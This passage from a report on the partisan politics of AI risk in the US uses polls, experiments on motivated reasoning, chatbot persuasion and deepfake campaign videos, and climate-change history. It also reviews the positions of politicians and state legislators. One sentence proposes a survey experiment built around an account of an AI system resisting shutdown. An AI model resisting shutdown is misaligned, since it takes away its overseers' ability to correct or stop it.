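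Now suppose the report comes from a group that campaigns for stricter rules on AI. Ann thinks the group would publish it 90% of the time if the claim were true and 30% of the time if it were false, so she counts it as three-to-one evidence for the claim. Ben agrees with the 90% but thinks the group would publish it 75% of the time even if the claim were false, so he counts it as only 1.2 to 1 (0.90/0.75) and moves from 20% to 23%. The gap between their estimates has grown from 40 points to 59, even though neither of them considered what their friends would say.

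Ben is right to discount the report if he has seen the group exaggerate before. But if he distrusts the group only because the other party likes it, his opinion of the group is biased, and that bias carries over to his conclusion about the report.

James Druckman and Mary McGrath made this argument about climate change in *Nature Climate Change* in 2019. They concluded that much of the evidence for biased reasoning about the climate also fits people who want to be accurate but trust different sources. It is hard to tell biased people from these accuracy-seekers by how they respond to an argument, because both discount what the other side tells them.

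A long run of evidence makes it a little easier to tell whether partisans' distrust is honest. Ten independent reports that each favored a claim by 1.2 to 1 would raise Ben's confidence in it from 20% to 61%. If partisans hear a lot of independent evidence and don't change their views at all, honest distrust becomes a less likely explanation. But most political news consists of reports that repeat one another, and ten of those don't count as ten independent reports.

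Kahan's gun experiment avoids part of the problem by asking only what a table shows, so participants don't have to decide whether to believe it. But some may read the table correctly and still choose the answer that favors their side. Kabir Khanna and Gaurav Sood tested for this in 2018 by waiting until people had seen the numbers before offering money for accurate answers. If the offer changes someone's answer, the person was probably supporting their side rather than misreading the data. Research on such payments suggests that they reduce the bias, so surveys without them may exaggerate how differently partisans see the facts.

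### Taking a position from a leader

Partisans can also adopt their party's position without examining the evidence. In 2003, the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen published experiments in which students read about a welfare policy and learned which party supported it. Their opinions depended far more on the party's position than on whether the policy was generous or strict. They denied that their party had influenced them, though they thought it would influence other people.

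Gabriel Lenz, a political scientist, found something similar among voters. For his 2012 book *Follow the Leader?*, he used repeated surveys of the same people. When a campaign drew attention to a policy, voters seldom switched to the candidate who agreed with them about it, and more often came to agree with the candidate they already preferred.

Following an elite cue like this can be reasonable for a voter who has no time to study AI and trusts a politician who has shared her values on other subjects. But this behavior isn't sharply distinct from what Kahan's theory describes, because Cohen also found that a party's support changed what the students assumed the policy would do.

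The two explanations lead to different predictions. If people take cues from political leaders, they need to know where those leaders stand, so the partisan gap should be wider among people who pay more attention to politics, regardless of their skill with numbers. It should also change quickly if the leaders change their minds. If people are instead protecting their place among friends, the gap should last longer, because their friends would have to change their minds too.

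### What the theory predicts for AI

Identity-protective cognition can't easily explain how the current partisan gap on AI began. When Pew found the parties equally concerned in 2025, worry about AI was almost no indication of a person's party, so there was no party view to protect. The earlier gap, with Republicans more concerned, had disappeared within two years, which would be odd if Republicans had come to treat worry about AI as a sign of loyalty. The theory better explains why a gap lasts than why it appears, and cue-taking more easily explains a quick reversal.

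If views on AI have since become a sign of party loyalty, Kahan's original theory predicts a larger gap between the parties among people who know more about AI. For example, Pew's 7-point gap in June 2026 could be the average of a 3-point gap among the less knowledgeable half of each party and an 11-point gap among the more knowledgeable half. A poll of that size could only just detect this pattern, because the 8-point difference between the two gaps would have a margin of error of about 7.6 points.

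Even a clear result would be hard to interpret. People who know a lot about AI probably also follow the news and hear what politicians say, so taking cues from politicians could produce the same pattern. Pew's finding that liberal Democrats and conservative Republicans changed most can't replace this test, because having strong political views is different from knowing about AI.

The theory also implies that people should be less biased when their own mistakes would hurt them. A worker who wrongly believes that AI can't do her job may put off retraining and be worse off later, but her opinion about extinction has no such consequence. Partisans should therefore differ less about the danger to their own jobs than about the danger to jobs in general. Annenberg's surveys don't show this. The partisan gap was 18 points when working people were asked about their own jobs or hours in the spring,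 and 16 points on employment in general that summer. The comparison is imperfect, however, because Democrats and Republicans may do different kinds of work.

### Deceptive campaign videos

In *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns*, Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke (2025) tested whether partisans excuse their own side's misuse of AI. In June 2024, they recruited 4,451 Americans in roughly equal groups of Democrats, Republicans and independents. A third of each group read that Democratic candidates were using AI to make videos of invented scenes involving their opponents. Another third read the same text about Republican candidates, and the rest read nothing. The table shows how the answers of partisans who read a text differed from those of partisans who read nothing.

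| Answer | Democrats, own party at fault | Democrats, other party at fault | Republicans, own party at fault | Republicans, other party at fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worry about AI in campaigns (scale of 1 to 7) | +0.68 | +1.02 | +0.06 | +0.43 |
| Using AI is not how campaigns should act (scale of 1 to 7) | +0.56 | +0.84 | +0.23 | +0.54 |
| Powerful AI should be stopped for now | +7 points | +12 points | 0 points | +5 points |

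Democrats and Republicans both reacted less strongly when their own party was at fault, by about 0.3 points on the two 7-point scales, with a margin of error of roughly 0.2. Democrats who read about Democratic deception were still much more worried than Democrats who read nothing. Republicans who read about Republican deception were no more worried about AI in campaigns than before, though slightly more likely to say campaigns shouldn't use it.

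This difference could arise without biased reasoning. A Democrat who trusts Democratic candidates may assume their videos are milder than the other party's, which is the kind of reasoning Ben used. The experiment can't distinguish that assumption from an unwillingness to think badly of one's own side.

Reading about a party's deceptive use of AI hardly affected how people rated the parties, except that Republicans who read about Democratic deception rated the Democratic Party 0.19 points lower on a 7-point scale. Jungherr and colleagues made 12 comparisons of this kind, and if those comparisons were independent, chance alone would produce at least one such result nearly half the time. Their conclusion that deceiving people with AI does not significantly hurt a party's standing seems fair.

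The effect on policy views was larger. Jungherr and colleagues asked whether people agreed with an immediate ban, at least for now, on building and using powerful AI. Among people who read nothing, 39% of Republicans and 28% of Democrats agreed. Among people who read about Republican deception, about 39% of Republicans and 40% of Democrats agreed. Democrats therefore went from 11 points below Republicans to about 1 point above, a 12-point change with a margin of error of about 8 points. Among people who read about Democratic deception, Democrats were still about 9 points below Republicans.

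A short text about fake videos changed how Democrats and Republicans compared in their support for halting AI, and the result depended on who was at fault. The text contained nothing about whether powerful AI is dangerous in other ways. Some Democrats evidently moved from disapproving of what Republicans did with AI to wanting the technology stopped. If this happens often, partisan anger over particular uses of AI could divide opinion along party lines on much broader questions.

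In another experiment that month, Jungherr and colleagues told people that candidates of all parties made such videos. Support for stopping AI was 38% in that group and 29% among people who had read nothing, so hearing about the videos can raise support even when no party is singled out.

One result does look like a partisan backlash. Participants also rated their preferred focus for AI regulation from 1 (strongly on safety) to 7 (strongly on innovation). After reading about Republican deception, Democrats moved 0.28 points toward safety and Republicans moved 0.27 points toward innovation. Jungherr and colleagues list the Republican result as support for their prediction of a move toward safety, but a positive number on their scale means a move toward innovation. This is a single small shift among many tests, so it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

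The participants came from an online panel, and Jungherr and colleagues didn't try to make the groups representative. Short texts may also have a weaker effect than months of news coverage, or their effect may fade within days.

### Telling people that a chatbot is biased

Chatbots can change people's minds on political questions, so it matters whether partisans will listen to one they associate with the other side. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, studied this with 2,144 Americans in December 2025 and January 2026. Each participant held a belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. They then had a three-round conversation with ChatGPT, which had instructions to change their minds without making anything up.

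Before the conversation, a quarter of the participants saw no warning, and another quarter read a general warning that AI systems can be biased. The other half read that ChatGPT's training data leaned toward the party they opposed. For half of that group, the warning also included facts about Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Republicans read about his donations to Democrats and saw a picture of him with Nancy Pelosi, while Democrats read about his donation to Trump's inauguration and saw a picture of him with Trump.

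Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. With the warning that included Altman, it fell by 0.86 points, or 28% less (plus or minus about 12 percentage points). The shorter partisan warning reduced persuasion by 23%, and the general warning made almost no difference. Without a warning, 34% of people dropped their belief entirely or switched to the economists' view, compared with 22% of those who saw the strongest warning.

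People who saw the strongest warning also wrote and argued more in the conversation. DiGiuseppe and Robison take this as a sign that the warning made people want to defend their side, which would fit Kahan's theory.

Their other results fit the theory less well. The warnings had about the same effect on strong and weak partisans, and on people who said they knew a lot about the topic and those who said they knew little. Under Kahan's original theory, the effect should be larger among the knowledgeable, although people are poor judges of their own knowledge. The warnings also reduced persuasion when the mistaken belief was unusual for the person's party, as with a Republican who favors rent control. That person has no party position to protect, so distrust of the source seems a better explanation.

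Even the strongest warning left about 72% of ChatGPT's persuasive effect intact, so people who thought the chatbot was against their side still moved toward its view. If people respond similarly to warnings about AI risk, a voter who regards an AI company as friendly to the other party would discount what its researchers say without ignoring it. This is a large extrapolation from three rounds of conversation about economics, and people may hold on harder to beliefs they have defended in public.

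Neither experiment tested loss-of-control risk. The closest either came was a question about stopping powerful AI, but participants were reacting to fake campaign videos. Toscano and Stone's experiment varied candidates' party and position on AI, but it measured whom people would vote for rather than what they believed about the danger.

A closer test could give everyone the same account of an AI system resisting shutdown, but randomly vary whether a Democratic or a Republican senator warns about it. If Republicans became more worried only when the Republican gave the warning, that would show that party influenced them, but not whether it did so through trust, cue-taking or fear for their standing. To narrow down the explanation, researchers could add a table of results on AI safety rules, built like the one on gun bans, and pay people for reading it correctly.

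## How climate change became partisan, and where AI is alike or different

The party-sorting view holds that climate change is a preview of AI, because the parties once agreed about this technical risk and their views now barely overlap. How well climate change predicts what will happen with AI depends on why opinion about climate split by party, which researchers still dispute, and on why opinion about several other risks did not.

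### Climate opinion since 1990

In *A Cooling Climate for Change?*, Guber (2013) compared Gallup polls from 1990, 2000 and 2010. In 1990, Democrats, independents and Republicans worried almost equally about global warming, and the same was true of five other environmental problems, including air pollution and the loss of rainforests. By 2010 the parties had moved apart on all six, and furthest on global warming.

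The table shows the share of each party who told Gallup that the effects of global warming had already begun. The 1998 figures come from Guber, those for 2001 to 2010 from McCright and Dunlap's *The Politicization of Climate Change and Polarization in the American Public's Views* (2011), and the latest from Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.*

| Year | Democrats | Republicans | Partisan gap |
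|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 46% | 47% | −1 |
| 2001 | 60% | 49% | +11 |
| 2004 | 57% | 42% | +15 |
| 2007 | 70% | 46% | +24 |
| 2008 | 76% | 42% | +33 |
| 2010 | 70% | 29% | +41 |
| 2026 | 82% | 28% | +54 |

The gaps for 2001 to 2010 use unrounded figures. The 2026 gap is probably a little too large for a strict comparison, because Gallup appears to count people who lean toward a party as independents, while McCright and Dunlap seem to have counted them with that party.

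Most of the change came from Democrats. Between 1998 and 2008, their share rose by 30 points while the Republican share fell by about 5. The Republican share then fell another 13 points in two years. It has hardly changed since 2010, while the Democratic share has risen another 12 points. Republican views changed more on what causes the warming. In Gallup's polls, the share blaming human pollution rose from 72% in 2001 to 90% in 2026 among Democrats, and fell from 52% to 28% among Republicans.

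Party is now a very good predictor of opinion on climate change. If the parties are equal in size, guessing in 2026 that every Democrat thought its effects had begun and that no Republican did would have been right 77% of the time. Guessing the same answer for everyone would have been right 55% of the time. Knowing a person's party therefore adds 22 percentage points of accuracy on climate change, compared with one point on Pew's main AI question.

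Unlike the partisan gap in ratings of the economy, the gap on climate has not reversed when a new president took office. Pew Research Center surveyed 3,524 adults in March for *Americans Are Increasingly Pessimistic About Avoiding the Worst Effects of Climate Change* (2026). Insurance Journal's *Americans Doubt Countries Will Do Enough to Tame Climate Change* (2026) reports that 87% of the Democrats and 31% of the Republicans in that survey wanted more federal climate policy. The gap on this question has been at least 51 points throughout the decade that Pew has asked it, including Biden's four years in office.

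### The debate over Kyoto

The earliest sign of sorting came during the 1997 debate over the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty to limit greenhouse gas emissions. *The impact of the fall 1997 debate about global warming* (Krosnick, Holbrook and Visser, 2000) reports interviews with 688 American adults in September and early October, just before the Clinton administration's campaign for the treaty, and with 725 others between late December and February, just after it.

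*American Opinion on Global Warming*, an article for general readers in *Resources*, reports that the share of Americans who thought the world had been warming rose from 77% to 79%. Among strong Democrats it rose from 72% to 86%, and among strong Republicans from 68% to 69%. The gap grew from 4 points to 17, which would have been hard to notice from the national total alone.

Krosnick and his colleagues think people took cues from leaders they trusted. President Bill Clinton and Vice President Al Gore called for action, while many prominent Republicans were skeptical. Consistent with this explanation, the partisan gap grew from 1 point to 20 among people who said they knew little about global warming, but only from 9 to 11 among those who said they knew more.

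The evidence is weaker than those numbers suggest. If strong Democrats and strong Republicans each made up 15% of the samples, each group had about 100 people per survey, and a 13-point change in the gap would have a margin of error of about 16 points. The gap grew on all four reported questions, but the same people answered all four, so the results are not independent. Gallup also found no gap between Democrats and Republicans as a whole in 1998. The Kyoto debate may have moved mainly the strongest partisans, its effect may have faded quickly, or Gallup's slightly different questions may explain the discrepancy.

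By the 2000s, the partisan gap over climate change was widest among people who said they understood it well. In McCright and Dunlap's pooled polls, 79% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans who said they understood global warming very well thought its effects had begun, a gap of 42 points. Among people who claimed less understanding, the gap was 18 points. Political cues may first move people who have no settled opinion, while well-informed partisans learn later which opinion belongs to their side. Kahan's theory of identity-protective cognition predicts the wider gap among the well-informed, but that pattern took years to appear.

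### Which side's messages mattered

In McCright and Dunlap's account, organized opposition came first. Conservative foundations and think tanks saw international environmental policy as a threat to free markets, so in the early 1990s they began attacking climate science, with support from oil and coal companies. After Republicans won Congress in 1994, their leaders promoted the few scientists who rejected the mainstream view. Reporters who wanted to present both sides gave those scientists more attention than their evidence deserved.

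McCright and Dunlap take this history from earlier research. Their own data come from ten Gallup polls of about 1,000 adults each, from 2001 to 2010. They found that party predicted climate opinion more strongly over time on all four questions they examined, after controlling for education, income, religiosity and other characteristics. This establishes that sorting happened, but not that industry or Republican leaders caused it.

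Brulle, Carmichael and Jenkins (2012), in *Shifting public opinion on climate change*, combined 74 surveys into a quarterly index of public concern from 2002 to 2010. They tested whether it changed with extreme weather, scientific information, news coverage, advocacy, the economy and statements by political leaders. Leaders' statements and the economy had the largest effects. Extreme weather had no effect, and scientific information had very little.

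Brulle and Jenkins (2012) argue in *Partisan Battles and Shifting Public Opinion on Climate Change* that Republicans played a leading part in the declines in public concern. Concern fell after Republicans began questioning the seriousness of climate change in 2007, and again when they fought a Senate climate bill from mid-2009.

But nine years provide only 36 quarters of data, which is not much for separating so many causes. The index also measures concern across the whole public, so a speech that raised concern among Democrats and lowered it equally among Republicans would leave the index unchanged. The study can therefore explain why national concern rose and fell better than why the parties diverged.

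Merkley and Stecula (2020), in *Party Cues in the News*, reached a very different conclusion about who drove climate skepticism among Republicans. They found that it rose after Democratic leaders became more prominent in news coverage of climate change. They measured skepticism with nearly 200 polls, quarterly from 2001 to 2014 and yearly from 1986, and used software to find party cues in the coverage. According to Big Think, changes in opinion did not predict later changes in the cues, which makes it less likely that politicians were simply following voters.

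Merkley and Stecula argue in the Breakthrough Institute's *How Liberal Elites Have Cued Climate Polarization* that Republicans heard far more about climate change from Democrats than from their own leaders. At times, Democratic politicians appeared in more than half of news stories about it, and at least 90% of their messages supported climate science or climate policy. Recently, Republican politicians have appeared in fewer than 10% of stories. While George W. Bush was president, under 20% of Republican messages cast doubt on the science.

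Gore is their main example. In 2007, the year after his documentary *An Inconvenient Truth* came out, he appeared in nearly a quarter of television network reports on climate change, and about 75% of Republicans had an unfavorable view of him. Merkley and Stecula also ran an experiment with 3,000 Americans recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Republicans became more skeptical of climate science when they saw Democratic politicians endorse it.

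The experiment shows that such a backlash can happen, at least briefly and among people who do online tasks. The historical claim is harder to establish. *Time to Wake Up*, a study of speeches in Congress from 1996 to 2015, found that politicians' attention to climate change responded to news stories and outside events, so the same event could have prompted Democrats to speak and separately made Republicans more skeptical. Counts of appearances may also understate the influence of people who denied climate change. *Debate*, the Breakthrough Institute's introduction to a reply by the writer George Marshall, includes the argument that a confident performer with a good story is more persuasive than a cautious scientist.

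The Gallup figures don't fit a simple backlash against Gore. The share of Republicans who thought the effects of global warming had begun was 45% in March 2006, two months before his film came out, 46% a year later and 42% in 2008. Those changes are within the margin of error. The share fell steeply only after Barack Obama had won the presidency, reaching 32% in March 2009. Democrats were then pressing for climate legislation, Republicans were attacking it and the economy was in recession, and a national poll can't show how much each contributed. Merkley and Stecula themselves find that Republican messages became more hostile to climate science and policy during Obama's presidency.

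A backlash also can't explain the 30-point rise among Democrats before 2008, which accounts for most of the early sorting. Democrats were probably following their own leaders, responding to the evidence, or both.

John McCain's support for climate policy did not stop Republican voters from becoming more doubtful about climate change. In 2008, when McCain was the Republican presidential candidate, the sociologist Riley Dunlap wrote for Gallup that it would be interesting to see whether his support for limits on emissions would influence them. Over the following year, the share of Republicans who believed the effects of climate change had begun fell by 11 points. McCain lost the election, and other Republicans were taking the opposite position on climate.

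These researchers disagree about which party's leaders did more to divide the public, but all of them give politicians a larger role than weather or scientific reports. Industry and politicians may both have contributed. Merkley and Stecula accept that the organized campaign may have influenced Republican officeholders, though they find little sign that it reached voters directly.

### Risks that did and did not sort

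Other risks help to show what was special about climate change.

| Risk | Did opinion sort by party? | Proposed reason |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | Yes, over about a decade | National politicians took opposite sides |
| Covid-19 | Yes, within months | Party leaders' messages diverged |
| HPV vaccine | Partly | Many parents first heard of it in disputes over mandates |
| Hepatitis B vaccine | No | Parents heard of it mainly from doctors |
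| Nanotechnology | No | Few people knew about it and neither party took it up |
| Genetically modified food | No | Neither party made it a cause |

The HPV and hepatitis B vaccines are useful to compare because both protect against sexually transmitted viruses that can cause cancer. After federal regulators approved the HPV vaccine in 2006, its maker, Merck, lobbied states to require it for schoolgirls. Rick Perry, the Republican governor of Texas, ordered such a requirement in 2007, but the legislature overruled him. States had required the hepatitis B vaccine with much less dispute. Kahan argued in *Science* in 2013 that parents learned about the hepatitis B vaccine from pediatricians and about the HPV vaccine from political news.

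That explanation is plausible, but the vaccines differed in other ways. Doctors usually gave the hepatitis B vaccine to infants, while the HPV campaign concerned girls approaching their teens, so parents' views on sex became part of the debate. The dispute also didn't divide neatly by party, since a Republican issued the best-known mandate.

Nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms and molecules, never became a partisan issue, though perhaps it could have. In 2009, Kahan and colleagues reported an experiment with more than 1,800 Americans, most of whom knew little about the technology. People who read a short, balanced description of its risks and benefits divided according to their cultural values, while those who read nothing did not. But outside the experiment, politicians gave the public little reason to think about nanotechnology.

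Genetically modified food is evidence against the idea that an issue becomes partisan because the news presents experts as divided. Merkley and Stecula found that, among stories that quoted an expert, about 40% of those on genetically modified food included another expert who contradicted the mainstream one, compared with 17% of those on climate change. Yet in a 2016 Pew survey, Republicans and Democrats were about equally likely to think the food was worse for health. Congress passed a labeling law that year with votes from both parties, so Congress can apparently act on an issue without the public dividing by party if the parties don't take opposite sides.

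During the Covid-19 pandemic, public opinion moved with politicians' messages. In the Breakthrough Institute essay, Merkley and Stecula write that many Republican leaders first dismissed the virus, then took it more seriously as the situation worsened, and that Republican voters moved with them. The parties' messages later diverged, and so did their supporters' opinions and behavior.

People can divide over science without hearing much from politicians, as they have over evolution. Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, found that conservatives who followed the news more closely were more skeptical of climate change, but no more likely to doubt evolution. Doubts about evolution probably come from religion instead. If people divided over AI because of religious objections to humanlike machines, that division might also be slow to change,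 whatever politicians said.

### Where AI resembles climate change in ways that matter

The most important similarity is that both risks lead to arguments about government power. According to McCright and Dunlap, conservatives saw climate policy as a threat to free markets, economic growth and national sovereignty. Strict AI rules raise the same objections, especially if they require an international agreement.

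On both climate change and AI, the parties divided over policy before they divided much over worry. Guber cites a 1998 study by Klineberg and colleagues, in which liberals and conservatives were similarly worried about the environment but wanted different policies. Annenberg found the same pattern for AI in its summer survey. On climate change, the parties later divided over worry too. Gallup reports that between 2009 and 2016, an average of 49% of Democrats and 15% of Republicans worried a great deal about climate change. Since 2017, the averages have been 69% and 11%.

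Most Republicans still want more AI regulation, which supporters of the cross-party view can cite. But in the survey just after the Kyoto debate, 80% of strong Republicans wanted the government to limit air pollution by businesses. That question was easy to say yes to, like the one about an AI "off switch", and the agreement did little to stop the parties from dividing on harder climate questions.

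Data centers give AI a more direct connection to environmental politics. Gallup now includes them in its questions about environmental worries. UPI (2026) reports that 46% of Americans worry a great deal about data centers' environmental impact, slightly more than the 44% who worry as much about climate change. A majority of Democrats worried a great deal about data centers' impact, compared with at most 38% of Republicans. The Annenberg surveys suggest that Republicans oppose data centers for other reasons, so this connection would divide the parties more on the environment than on loss-of-control risk.

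### Differences that could slow or prevent sorting

Democrats and Republicans have switched places on which party worries more about AI, which they never did on climate change in this record. The two parties were at first equally likely to say that the effects of warming had begun, but Democrats then became more likely to say so and remained so. The reversal on AI suggests that concern about it is less firmly tied to either party's beliefs than concern about climate change, and it makes another reversal easier to imagine, but it isn't evidence that the parties will stay close together.

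Climate and AI regulation also impose costs on different people. Limits on fossil fuels can raise energy bills and threaten jobs in places that produce oil and coal. During the Kyoto debate, the share of Americans willing to pay higher utility bills to reduce air pollution from generating electricity fell from 77% to 72%. The costs of AI rules would fall first on technology companies and their investors, and limits on data centers might keep electricity bills down. Politicians would therefore have fewer angry voters to mobilize against AI rules, at least until people came to depend on services that the rules restricted. But if McCright and Dunlap are right about the role of ideas about markets, household cost can't be the main reason climate opinion became partisan.

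Leaders of AI companies have publicly warned that their own technology is dangerous, while oil and coal companies helped spread doubt about climate science. This difference matters more if organized doubt was the main reason climate change became partisan, because AI has no united industry to finance a similar campaign. If politicians' cues were the main reason, warnings from company heads may do little to keep the parties in agreement.

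The climate record gives some support to the pessimistic answer. McCright and Dunlap report that many fossil fuel companies, though not ExxonMobil, stopped attacking climate science after Kyoto. Think tanks and politicians continued the attacks. The partisan gap on whether warming had begun still grew from 11 points in 2001 to 41 in 2010. Company leaders who warn about AI may also have less credibility than their positions suggest, since few Americans trust businesses to use it responsibly.

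### Comparisons that predict little

Climate change became partisan even though experts largely agreed about it, while genetically modified food did not, despite arguments between experts. AI researchers disagree far more about extinction risk than climate scientists do about the human causes of warming. That disagreement should affect how confident anyone is about the risk, but it is little help in predicting whether the parties will divide over it. At most, it makes division easier once it begins, because each side can quote respected researchers without looking for a few dissenters.

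Visible harm is an equally poor guide to whether an issue will become partisan. People could see the effects of Covid-19 in hospitals and among their relatives, and the parties still diverged. Brulle, Carmichael and Jenkins found no effect of extreme weather on concern about climate change, although Gallup reports that worry rose by at least five points in each of three unusually warm winters. Even if visible harm raises concern in both parties, the gap between them can grow. A serious AI accident could also lead to a dispute over who caused it.

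The partisan gap on AI has moved faster than the climate gap did. The gap on Pew's main AI question moved 20 points in three years, or about 7 a year, while the climate gap took 12 years to go from −1 to +41, or 3.5 points a year. This comparison is less informative than it looks, because 13 of the 20 points on AI only erased the earlier Republican lead, and the climate gap also moved in bursts, growing by about 10 points between March 2007 and March 2008.

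Warming happens over decades, while AI companies release new systems every few months. This faster pace could slow partisan sorting if new events lead a party to change its position before its voters learn it, or speed it up if they give politicians more occasions to take opposite sides.

### Whether climate change supports a prediction

Climate change becoming partisan is weak evidence on its own that AI risk will too. Climate change comes to mind because it became partisan, and people seldom discuss the politics of risks that never divided anyone. Of the six cases in the table, two sorted clearly and one partly. That share overstates how common sorting is, because researchers chose several of the cases for being controversial and left out uncontroversial ones such as antibiotics and medical X-rays.

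The prediction is stronger if it rests on what the issues that became partisan have in common. Opinion on climate change and Covid-19 split by party when the two parties' national leaders publicly disagreed about what the government should do. Hepatitis B vaccination, nanotechnology and genetically modified food never had such a dispute. People already argue about what the government should do about AI, so the main uncertainty is whether party leaders will consistently take opposite sides.

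With so few cases, that pattern could be a coincidence. Voters may also be partly influencing politicians, who have more reason to take opposite sides when their voters already disagree. The Kyoto surveys are some evidence that politicians can divide first, since before the debate began, strong partisans were only 4 points apart on whether the world had been warming.

A small partisan gap over AI risk today is only mildly reassuring. Gallup found no partisan gap in 1998 over whether global warming had begun, but ten years later the gap was 33 points. Issues that at first avoid a partisan split can also develop one later. Soon after the 2020 election, Merkley and Stecula described vaccines as having broad support in both parties. But Pew found that the share of Republicans who wanted public schools to require childhood vaccines fell from 79% in 2019 to 57% in 2023, while the Democratic share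 stayed at about 85%.

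## What politicians, companies and donors have signalled about AI

Voters can follow their party on AI only if they can tell where it stands. That was fairly easy during the Kyoto debate, because leading Democrats and many leading Republicans took opposite sides. Trump has given the clearest cue on AI, but many officeholders in his party have contradicted him. Democrats mostly agree about data centers and technology billionaires, but they are much less united on whether AI could escape human control.

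### Trump and the Republicans

In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told an international AI summit in Paris that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. The Trump administration later renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. *How New Issues Become Polarized*, by Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, cites both as signs that AI policy was becoming more partisan.

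That spring, House Republicans passed Trump's One Big Beautiful Bill Act with a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws. HeadTopics' *Voters Reject AI Giants* describes this as nearly every House Republican voting to override state rules. But the bill was mainly about tax and spending, so the vote is weak evidence of what members thought of AI. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted separately on the moratorium and removed it by 99 to 1. Senators were less united than that count suggests, because Ted Cruz, the Republican who had championed the moratorium, joined the majority once it was clear that he would lose.

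Fortune (2025) reports that Trump then tried to limit state AI laws without Congress by signing an order on December 11, a day after declaring his administration "committed to total dominance in technology". A president can't repeal a state law, so the order relied on lawsuits and threats to withhold federal money. In February 2026, Trump told NBC that people had similarly predicted that the internet and robots would destroy jobs, and that smart people end up "doing great".

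Trump's cues in the autumn were harder to read. The Pulse of NH reports that he had called warnings about AI a "hoax", yet in late September he met technology leaders at the White House and said they had signed a "constitution" to police themselves. The document, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, is a voluntary agreement on internal controls and outside auditors. Republicans who trust Trump could worry less about AI because they conclude that it isn't dangerous, or because they conclude that it is dangerous but he has dealt with it.

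Other Republicans have openly disagreed with him. In November 2025, Fortune reported that Hawley and some other Republicans were uneasy about the spread of data centers and its effect on electricity rates. Hawley had also introduced bills with Richard Blumenthal, a Democratic senator from Connecticut. A September 2025 bill would have the Energy Department test the most advanced AI systems for dangers that include loss of control, and an October bill would keep companion chatbots away from children.

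Florida governor Ron DeSantis proposed a state AI "bill of rights" in December 2025 and defended states' right to regulate AI. In Utah, a Republican legislator wrote a bill to make AI companies publish safety plans, and in February 2026 the White House told the state's Republican senators that it opposed the bill. A Republican in either state who took cues from party leaders would have had to choose between the president and the party's local leaders.

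Most of this dissent concerns who should regulate AI, how to protect children and who pays for electricity. A governor who wants to regulate chatbots is not necessarily warning about extinction. The testing bill is an exception, but probably far fewer voters have heard of it than have heard Trump. Merkley and Stecula counted how often each party's politicians appeared in climate news. A similar count for AI would help show whether Republican voters hear the dissenters at all.

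### Democratic positions

Democrats campaigned in 2026 against data centers and the people who finance them. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Sherrod Brown in Ohio, Gina Hinojosa in Texas and Rebecca Cooke in Wisconsin used voters' unease about the facilities to defeat Republican incumbents. After the election, Greg Casar, who chairs the House progressive caucus, said the new majority had to protect Americans from "AI billionaires". Senator Ed Markey promised that technology executives would receive many subpoenas.

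Some Democrats have also talked about extinction. In his victory speech, Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia said that "tech titans build bunkers" while they warn that their AI could end humanity, NDTV Profit reports. He was using the companies' warnings to attack the rich, which is different from arguing that the warnings are correct, so a Democratic voter could cheer the line without thinking extinction is likely.

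Bernie Sanders, an independent senator who sits with the Democrats, has gone further. HeadTopics reports that he wants to pause the development of frontier AI, the most advanced systems, until the country has a cabinet-level agency for it. (HeadTopics is an automated summary that puts the 2026 midterms in 2024, so its details need care.)

Other Democrats are more cautious. Representative Valerie Foushee, who co-chairs the House Democratic Commission on AI, promised to regulate chatbots and require transparency and technical standards. Jimmy Panetta of California spoke of concerns about the technology but stressed "preserving American innovation and competitiveness", a phrase many Republicans could also have used.

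So a Democrat who follows the news gets a clear cue on data centers and a much weaker one on losing control of AI. This matches the polls, in which the parties differ more on AI's environmental effects than on extinction. But the cues may not have caused the difference, because the parties already disagreed about the environment.

Data centers are also where the two parties' leaders come closest to taking opposite sides, yet Republican voters have turned against nearby ones despite Trump's support for building them. Local critics interviewed for PBS's *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms* complained of noise, falling property values and heavy use of energy and water, all of which residents can check. Few can judge whether an AI system might escape control, so Republicans may rely more on Trump's view of that risk.

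### How state legislators divided over AI

Politicians wrote AI laws for several years before the parties had recognizable positions. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff studied this period (2019 to 2022) using a survey of state legislators and four cases of new regulation. In their account, four choices can turn a new issue into a party dispute: how people define the problem, what kind of rule they propose, who argues for and against it, and which older policy area they link the issue to.

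For the survey, Jacobson and colleagues emailed 7,355 legislators in December 2021 and received answers from 129 offices in 44 states. The table shows some of the results.

| Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's social and ethical risks are a major concern | 76% | 70% | +6 |
| Would support privacy legislation | 70% | 61% | +9 |
| Prefer formal government regulation of AI | 67% | 38% | +29 |
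| Risks outweigh benefits: personalized recommendations | 53% | 48% | +5 |
| Risks outweigh benefits: autonomous vehicles | 28% | 31% | −3 |
| Risks outweigh benefits: automation of labor | 30% | 18% | +12 |
| Risks outweigh benefits: police use | 51% | 18% | +33 |
| Risks outweigh benefits: autonomous weapons | 65% | 29% | +36 |

The parties were close on whether AI was risky and far apart on formal regulation, much like the public in 2026. The sample included only about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans, so the margin of error on each gap is about 18 points. The gaps on regulation, policing and weapons are larger than that, but the agreement on risk is less certain, because a true gap of 20 points on ethical risks could easily have shown up as 6. Fewer than 2% of the legislators replied, and those who did may have been unusually interested in AI.

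In 2019, a Republican legislator in Idaho proposed a bill on software that estimates the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. Supporters first argued that such software could be racially biased. When opponents disputed this, supporters objected to the software's secrecy instead and dropped a requirement that it be free of bias. The bill then passed unanimously. A trade group for bail insurers, who lose business when courts release people without bail, had helped write the bill, so the agreement was partly due to an industry protecting its income.

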